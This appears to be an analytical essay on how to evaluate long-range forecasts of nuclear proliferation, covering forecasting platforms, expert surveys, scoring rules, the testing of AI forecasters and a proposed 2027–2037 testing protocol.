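| Saudi Arabia gets a weapon before 2035 | 20% | 76 | January 2025 |
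| South Korea gets a weapon before 2035 | 6% | 76 | January 2025 |

At the pace of 1988–2022, the chance of at least one new state testing between June 2026 and the end of 2029 would be about 27%, half the Metaculus figure. There will be only one outcome to score. If nobody tests, the Metaculus forecast will have a Brier score of 0.30 and the forecast from the historical pace will have 0.07. If somebody does, the scores will be 0.20 and 0.53.

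The 55% is also hard to reconcile with Metaculus forecasts for individual countries. Metaculus' *Will these countries obtain a nuclear weapon before 2030?* (2024) gave eight countries probabilities ranging from 4% for South Korea to 0.1% for Finland, which add up to 10.8%. Adding Iran's 27% gives 38%, which is the highest possible chance that at least one of the nine gets a weapon. The other 17 percentage points would have to come from countries outside those nine. If anything, the 55% should be the lower figure, because its question requires a nuclear test. The forecasts for the eight countries date from January 2025 and may have risen since, but more likely the 61 people who answered the general question were not representative of the 623 who answered the one about Iran.

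The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, asked how many countries would have nuclear warheads in 2024, 2030 and 2050. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters' median answers were nine, ten and eleven. Nine was right for 2024, but assuming no change would have given the same answer. The 2030 median is hard to score because it doesn't include a probability or name a country. Only three specialists in nuclear risk answered the question.

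When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. Across all subjects, individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicts no change, and superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, though the evidence that it beat the no-change rule is weak. The next group of questions resolves in 2030.

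*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters. They typically spent nine hours on two questionnaires, while the 1997 experts had spent about one hour on proliferation. The median expert gave Iran a 25% chance of acquiring a weapon by 2030, close to the Metaculus figure a year later. Very few of the experts were from the Middle East or East Asia, which contain most of the countries that worry forecasters.

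The forecasts that have resolved were easy, so getting them right is little evidence that forecasters can predict proliferation five years ahead. Manifold's *Will a new nation possess nuclear weapons by 2025?* resolved as "no". The deadline in Good Judgment Open's *Will Iran detonate a nuclear device before 1 January 2026?* (2024) passed without a detonation. In November 2025, about 1,200 Metaculus forecasters gave Iran a 0.1% chance of having a weapon before 2026.

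### More frequent events

Forecasters could get feedback sooner by predicting events that often come before a bomb. Three candidates are a finding by the IAEA's board that a state has broken its safeguards obligations, a notice of withdrawal from the NPT, and a new enrichment or reprocessing plant.

These events are rare. The IAEA's board found states in non-compliance seven times from 1991 to 2025: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran, Syria, and then Iran again. At that pace, twenty findings would take about a century. Only North Korea has given notice of withdrawal, in 1993 and 2003, so withdrawals are rarer than new nuclear states. New enrichment and reprocessing plants are probably more common, but another plant in France isn't evidence of proliferation. A state's first plant is much more informative, but there are far fewer of those. A plant's opening can also be hard to date. For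 example, it would be hard to score a forecast of when Iran's uninspected plant at Isfahan would open.

Skill at predicting these events may not carry over to weapons decisions, because different people make the decisions. When the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council, 23 of its 35 members voted in favor and Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to the Hezbollah-affiliated Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*. Someone may have predicted that vote well just by knowing a lot about diplomacy in Vienna.

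Forecasts of withdrawal from the NPT have the same problem. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported on the debate in Iran's parliament that November. Al-Ahed describes a withdrawal bill that still needed the speaker's approval before lawmakers could debate it, and quotes the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council as saying that Iran remained committed to not building weapons but might withdraw in response to threats. On his account, Iran could leave the treaty without building a bomb, so a forecaster who predicted both could be right only about the withdrawal.

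Traders in a tiny Manifold market, *U.S. – Iran nuclear milestones in 2026*, also seem to have seen withdrawal and testing as quite separate. In March 2026, they gave a 37% chance that Iran would give notice of withdrawal by the end of the year and a 2% chance that it would test a weapon.

Past cases are a stronger reason for doubt. Of the four states that have acquired a nuclear weapon since 1970, only North Korea had ever belonged to the NPT beforehand, so India, Pakistan and South Africa could not have withdrawn from it first. Of the six states that the IAEA's board has found in non-compliance, only North Korea has built a weapon. A forecaster who correctly predicted every withdrawal and non-compliance finding, and treated each as a warning of a new weapon, would have missed three of the four new nuclear states and raised several false alarms.

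The arithmetic shows where the untested part of such a forecast lies. Suppose a state has a 10% chance of leaving the NPT within ten years, a 40% chance of getting a weapon if it leaves, and a 2% chance if it stays. Its overall chance is

$$0.10 \times 0.40 + 0.90 \times 0.02 = 5.8\%.$$

If the chance of a weapon after withdrawal is really 10%, the overall chance of a weapon falls to 2.8%. Scoring the withdrawal forecast doesn't test the estimate of what happens after withdrawal, so the weapon forecast can be twice too high even if the withdrawal forecast is exactly right.

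So far, short-range accuracy hasn't helped much in deciding whose long-range forecasts to believe. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on resolved questions and their views on risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Tetlock and colleagues are more hopeful. In their data, accuracy seemed to fall more slowly at longer horizons for groups that did better from the start, and they propose testing whether this holds in general. If it does, a good record on five-year forecasts would be some evidence of skill at ten-year forecasts.

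They also suggest simulations, such as artificial battlefields or markets, in which researchers can run history many times and know the true probability of each outcome. Forecasters would get quick feedback and learn how well they judge risk inside the simulation. But a simulated government may not decide to build a bomb for the same reasons as a real one.

### Better questions

Forecasters need a scale fine enough for rare events. The scale used in 1988 and 1997 had steps of 10 percentage points, so Metaculus' 4% for South Korea and 0.1% for Finland would both have been rounded to zero. The first probability is forty times the second, and over several decades and many countries such differences would determine whose forecasts were better.

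Tetlock and colleagues recommend asking each forecaster how likely the event is ever to happen and, if it does, by what dates it is 25%, 50% and 75% likely to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that a country will ever get the bomb and, if it does, a 25% chance that it will have done so by 2035, 50% by 2045 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each by 40% gives overall probabilities of 10%, 20% and 30%. Researchers can score these dated probabilities but not the 40% itself, which has no deadline.

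This method also prevents the odd timelines that result when different people answer different questions. The Metaculus forecasts for Iran were 27% before 2030, 70% before 2035 and 75% before 2041. These imply a yearly risk of about 7% through 2029, 16% from 2030 to 2034 and 3% from 2035 to 2040. The peak probably exists only because the 2035 forecast came from a different group of people and was made before the strikes of June 2025.

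One person's forecasts for different periods can also be inconsistent. Most people in the 1988 and 1997 studies who gave an event at least a 10% chance within five years raised their probabilities for ten and twenty-five years by less than the compounding formula implies. The proliferation experts came closest to the formula. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that people stay too close to their first number. That is plausible, but the formula is only a rough standard, because the risk from an unpromising weapons program may well fall over time. Researchers could test the explanation by asking half of the forecasters about the longest period first. If that half gives much higher probabilities for twenty-five years than the other half, the order of the questions is the cause.

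Conditional questions can separate a mistake about a weapons program from a mistake about whether someone will stop it. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people forecasting in 1997 whether North Korea would be a nuclear power by 2007. One gives the regime a 20% chance of surviving and a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it does. The other gives it a 90% chance of surviving and a 20% chance of getting the bomb if it does. Both therefore put the overall chance of a nuclear North Korea at 18%. The regime survived and tested a bomb in 2006, so both would get the same poor score on an ordinary question. Separate questions about survival and the bomb would have shown that the first forecaster was more accurate about the nuclear program and the second about the regime.

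For Iran, forecasters could give the chance of a further attack, the chance that Iran gets a weapon if it is attacked again, and the chance that it gets one if it isn't. Only one of the last two forecasts can be scored. Metaculus had a similar pair of questions on whether there would be ten or more nuclear states by 2035, depending on who won the 2024 US presidential election. The forecast was 75% under the election result that happened and 61% under the other, and Metaculus annulled the second question. We can't treat the difference between forecasts with and without an attack as the effect of the attack, because governments tend to attack the programs that worry them most. With forecasts for many countries over many years, though, researchers could learn whether forecasters are accurate when nobody intervenes.

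Forecasters need to agree beforehand on whether undeclared weapons count. Under the rule for the Metaculus question on a new nuclear state, a country in Pakistan's position between 1987 and 1998 would not count, because it had a weapon but hadn't tested one. The "by 2025" market on Manifold would have counted an official claim as well as a test. Its traders asked what would happen if Ukraine rebuilt a weapon, and traders in the other market asked what would happen if Russia split into two nuclear states. Good Judgment Open excluded dirty bombs and small experiments that produce no nuclear explosion.

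Ideally, forecasters would answer separate questions about a nuclear test, an official declaration, and possession as judged by a panel of specialists. The panel should give its verdict at the deadline and again ten years later, since South Africa's bomb stayed secret for more than a decade. With so few events, the choice of definition could change forecasters' scores, though it doesn't always. When Tetlock and colleagues recoded India as a declared nuclear power in 1988–93, the five-year scores of experts and generalists stayed the same to two decimal places.

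### Bets between skeptics and optimists

Tetlock and colleagues want skeptics and optimists to design a study together and say in advance what they expect it to show. In their example, each side predicts the effect size, which is the gap between experts and non-experts measured in standard deviations. Skeptics might expect 0 beyond five years, with a standard deviation of 0.10 to express their uncertainty. Optimists might expect 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.15.

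The result then shifts the odds between the camps by a ratio that anyone can calculate. If $d$ is the effect size observed, $s$ is the sampling error, and $N(d; m, v)$ is the height at $d$ of a normal curve with mean $m$ and variance $v$,

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{N(d;\ 0.20,\ 0.15^2+s^2)}{N(d;\ 0,\ 0.10^2+s^2)}.$$

The proliferation experts' lead in the 1988 and 1997 studies was 0.40. If a new study found the same lead with no sampling error, the evidence would favor the optimists by about 800 to 1. With 126 independent cases, the number of candidate-and-period pairs in the old studies, the sampling error would be about 0.09 and the ratio 34 to 1. With 23 cases, the number of different candidates, the ratio would be about 3 to 1, and a skeptic who started out 90% confident would reasonably still be 75% confident.

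The bet's usefulness is therefore limited by the number of independent cases, and adding horizons or repeating the questions every month doesn't help. The camps would also have to agree on who counts as an expert and on the comparison group, because experts easily look impressive next to people who know nothing about the subject. Tetlock and colleagues suggest letting each side nominate questions that it expects the other to find hard. Skeptics might choose countries whose politics look unstable, while optimists might choose countries with a long record of suspicious purchases. The biases in these choices should partly cancel out.

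### AI forecasters

Language models can forecast for every state and every horizon at almost no cost and without fatigue. Testing them on past events is difficult, because text written after an event probably included the outcome in their training data. Instructing a model to forecast as if the year were 1990 doesn't remove the information that Pakistan tested a bomb in 1998. Even if its answer never mentions the test, it may give Pakistan's nuclear program more attention than people did in 1990.

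Fixed sets of old questions go out of date quickly. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) mentions a set that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, and notes that the newest models of 2024 already had training data from after that period. It proposes a benchmark that keeps adding new questions, which both people and models answer before anyone knows the outcome.

The same work describes a tournament in which a combination of several language models rivaled human forecasters, but it had too few questions for a firm conclusion. Developers have since replaced those models several times, so the result is a poor guide to how a 2026 model compares with specialists on geopolitics. People have also underestimated how fast AI improves. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters in the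 2022 tournament had given only a 2.3% chance. Metaculus now runs tournaments for AI bots, which can provide more recent comparisons, though mostly over months rather than years.

Language models whose training data end early are only slightly useful for testing long-range forecasts of proliferation. North Korea's first nuclear test was in 2006, before anyone had built a large language model, so the training data of any such model probably cover all ten acquisitions. A model with data up to the end of 2021 could make a fair five-year forecast for the end of 2026 if nobody had updated it since. But no new state is known to have acquired a weapon in that time, so the test could show only whether the model raises false alarms. Researchers could still test it on the IAEA's findings about Iran.

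To test a model's forecasts for Pakistan or North Korea, researchers would need to train it only on text published before, say, 1970. There is far less of that text, and later editions with new introductions could easily end up in the training data. Researchers could check for such leaks by asking the model about events from 1971 that nobody could have predicted. If a model passed this check but forecast badly, we wouldn't know whether the future was unpredictable or the model was weak.

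Another method lets a current model search only an archive of web pages saved before the event. This stops the model from looking up the answer, but the answer could still be in its training data, so the event has to be later than that data. A forecast may also be bad because the archive is missing an important page. For long horizons, the only clean test of today's models is to record their forecasts now and wait. Running a model a thousand times doesn't shorten the wait, since every run is tested on the same few events.

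### A protocol for 2027 to 2037

The following test could start on 1 January 2027. The organizers would begin with the non-nuclear states in Bleek's chronology that still exist, about twenty. Skeptics and optimists would take turns adding others until the list had forty. It would then stay fixed, with a forty-first entry for any other state, so that a surprise would still be scored.

The forecasters would be proliferation specialists, superforecasters without special knowledge, and several AI models, each with a recorded training cutoff. Statistical models could enter too. Each forecaster would use the "if ever, when" method to give the probability that each state would test a weapon, declare that it had one, possess one, or start a weapons program. They would also forecast the three kinds of more frequent event, and estimate how likely an attack on each state's nuclear sites was and what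 difference it would make. The organizers would publish the dated forecasts and the reasons for them, and store copies with several institutions in case one closed.

Every forecaster would have to beat two baselines written down on the first day. One is the historical rate, calculated separately for states with and without a weapons program. The other uses four questions that Tetlock and colleagues think may capture most of what experts know:

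1. Does the state have an active weapons program?
2. Does it see a threat to its existence?
3. Could alliances or treaties calm its fears?
4. Could sanctions, strikes or economic help make it give up?

A "yes" to either of the first two questions or a "no" to any of the others counts as a warning sign. The organizers would set a probability for each number of warning signs before they saw any forecasts. If experts' forecasts aren't more accurate than this rule, governments don't need to ask for them.

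The main score would compare the probability that each forecaster gave to what happened with the probability that the baseline gave, multiplied over all the states:

$$R = \prod_i \frac{\text{forecaster's probability of the outcome for state } i}{\text{baseline's probability of the outcome for state } i}.$$

The logarithm of $R$ is the forecaster's total advantage on the log score. Tetlock and colleagues recommend log scoring when missing a disaster would be especially bad. The organizers would also report Brier scores.

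A reasonable standard for skill is $R$ of at least 20 against each baseline. If the baseline's probabilities are right and the states are independent, $R$ averages 1. Since $R$ can't be negative, its chance of reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however few events there are. The organizers would count linked events, such as those in India and Pakistan in 1998, as one episode. They would also require at least two separate episodes and an $R$ that stays above 1 without the episode that helped the forecaster most.

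For example, suppose two unrelated states test a weapon. A forecaster gave them probabilities of 60% and 10%, and the baseline gave them 20% and 1%, so she gains a factor of $3 \times 10 = 30$. She also gave 40% to a state that did not test, where the baseline gave 10%, which multiplies her score by $0.6/0.9$. If she agreed with the baseline about every other state, $R$ is 20. Without her best episode, which contributed the factor of 10, $R$ is 2, so she passes.

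The next table applies this standard to each horizon. The last column gives the rough probability of two or more events if they continue at their historical pace. That pace is based on the seven IAEA findings and two withdrawal notices for the three-year test, and on Hymans's count of ten since 1970 for program starts.

| Horizon | First scored | Events that count | Result that would count as skill | Chance of at least two events |
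|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | January 2030 | IAEA findings, withdrawal notices, first enrichment or reprocessing plants | $R \ge 20$, for these events only | At least 16%, plus whatever new plants add |
| 5 years | January 2032 | Program starts and first tests | $R \ge 20$ | About 40% |
| 10 years | January 2037 | First tests | $R \ge 20$ | About 22% |

The three-year test can't show skill at predicting weapons, because there is a 77% chance that no new state will detonate a weapon within three years. The 40% estimate for five years is probably too high, because new programs have become rarer since the 1970s and some will still be secret in 2032. The panel's second verdict, ten years later, could change the result.

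The forecasters should update their probabilities every January to show how early they noticed a change. But those updates would cover nearly the same years, so the organizers shouldn't multiply the scores from different updates together. Only forecasts starting in 2037 and 2047 would add separate ten-year periods. Over all thirty years, the chance of at least two new states testing would be about 74%.

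Forecasters who overestimate the risk could be identified much sooner. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the forty listed states a 10% chance of testing a nuclear weapon within ten years, while the baseline gives each about 2%. If none of them does, $R$ will be about 1/28, which is strong evidence for the baseline.
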